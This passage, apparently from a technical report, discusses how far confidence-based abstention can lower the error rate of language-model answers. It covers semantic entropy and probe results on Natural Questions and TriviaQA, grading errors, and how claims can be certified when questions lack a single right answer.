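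Errors like these limit how low selective error can go. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions get unanimous answers, and 15 of those answers are wrong. Even the strictest threshold, unanimity, leaves a selective error of 5%.

Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, show that a stricter threshold can achieve little. The table gives selective error before and after the model was trained for accuracy.

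| Coverage | Semantic entropy, before | Semantic entropy, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.6% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| 32.5% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 31.1% |
| 14.7% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 23.8% |

After the training, using semantic entropy to cut coverage from 51% to 15% lowered the error only from 43% to 37%, presumably because the model had become more consistent in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The probe did much better on the same answers, so a different score can sometimes find errors that semantic entropy misses even at a higher threshold. The error also depends on the questions. On TriviaQA, without any accuracy training, only 3.2% of the Qwen3-8B answers selected by semantic entropy were wrong at 46% coverage.

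Confident errors are also more common on unfamiliar questions. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA and then used it on Natural Questions. It gave 4.3% of the answers a probability above 85% of being right, and 33.8% of those were wrong, compared with 11.3% on TriviaQA.

Part of a measured error floor may come from correct answers being graded as wrong. Terven and colleagues' software counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed reference answer after minor clean-up. In one sample, a reviewer accepted 40 of the 62 answers the software had marked wrong. The sample was not random, so this proportion can't be applied to the whole test. On Natural Questions, the selector still did not clearly beat always abstaining when the corrected labels were used.

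Evidence from outside the model can reveal errors that the model makes confidently. A web search may correct a false date, but Kalai and colleagues note that it may not help with a miscounted letter. A short program would count the letters correctly every time.

### Questions without a single right answer

All these measurements require someone to decide which answers are right. For a question such as "Should I accept this job?", there may be no right answer, and then "every flagged answer is correct" has no definite meaning. Sometimes more context is enough to give the question a right answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about mobile phones. But if two people disagree about how much time with their children a higher salary is worth, more facts may not settle it.

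A developer could still certify the factual claims within a piece of advice. A model might flag "your contract requires two months' notice" as "definitely" and leave "you should resign" unflagged. The developer must specify whether the guarantee covers each claim or the whole text. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. A biography with 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, has about a 55% chance of being free of errors.

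Another possible claim is that a statement appears in a given source. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala that similarly defines facts as the statements that documents of a given kind can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Software can check whether a quotation is in a document, but the document may be wrong.

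For a contested judgement, a developer could certify how a specified group would respond, for example that at least 80% of a panel of employment lawyers would find the advice acceptable. Given the panel's verdicts on a calibration set, the methods of the previous section can limit how often flagged advice falls short of that standard. This limit applies only to that panel and that distribution of questions, and a different panel might reject the same advice.

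Checking whether a model's decision is stable doesn't require a panel. One test in Artificial Analysis's Decision Index checks whether the decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a program could try them all and flag a decision only if the model chose the same option each time. The flag would guarantee that the choice did not depend on the order in those 24 runs. A model with a fixed bias towards one option would also pass, so the label should read "unaffected by order" instead of "definitely".
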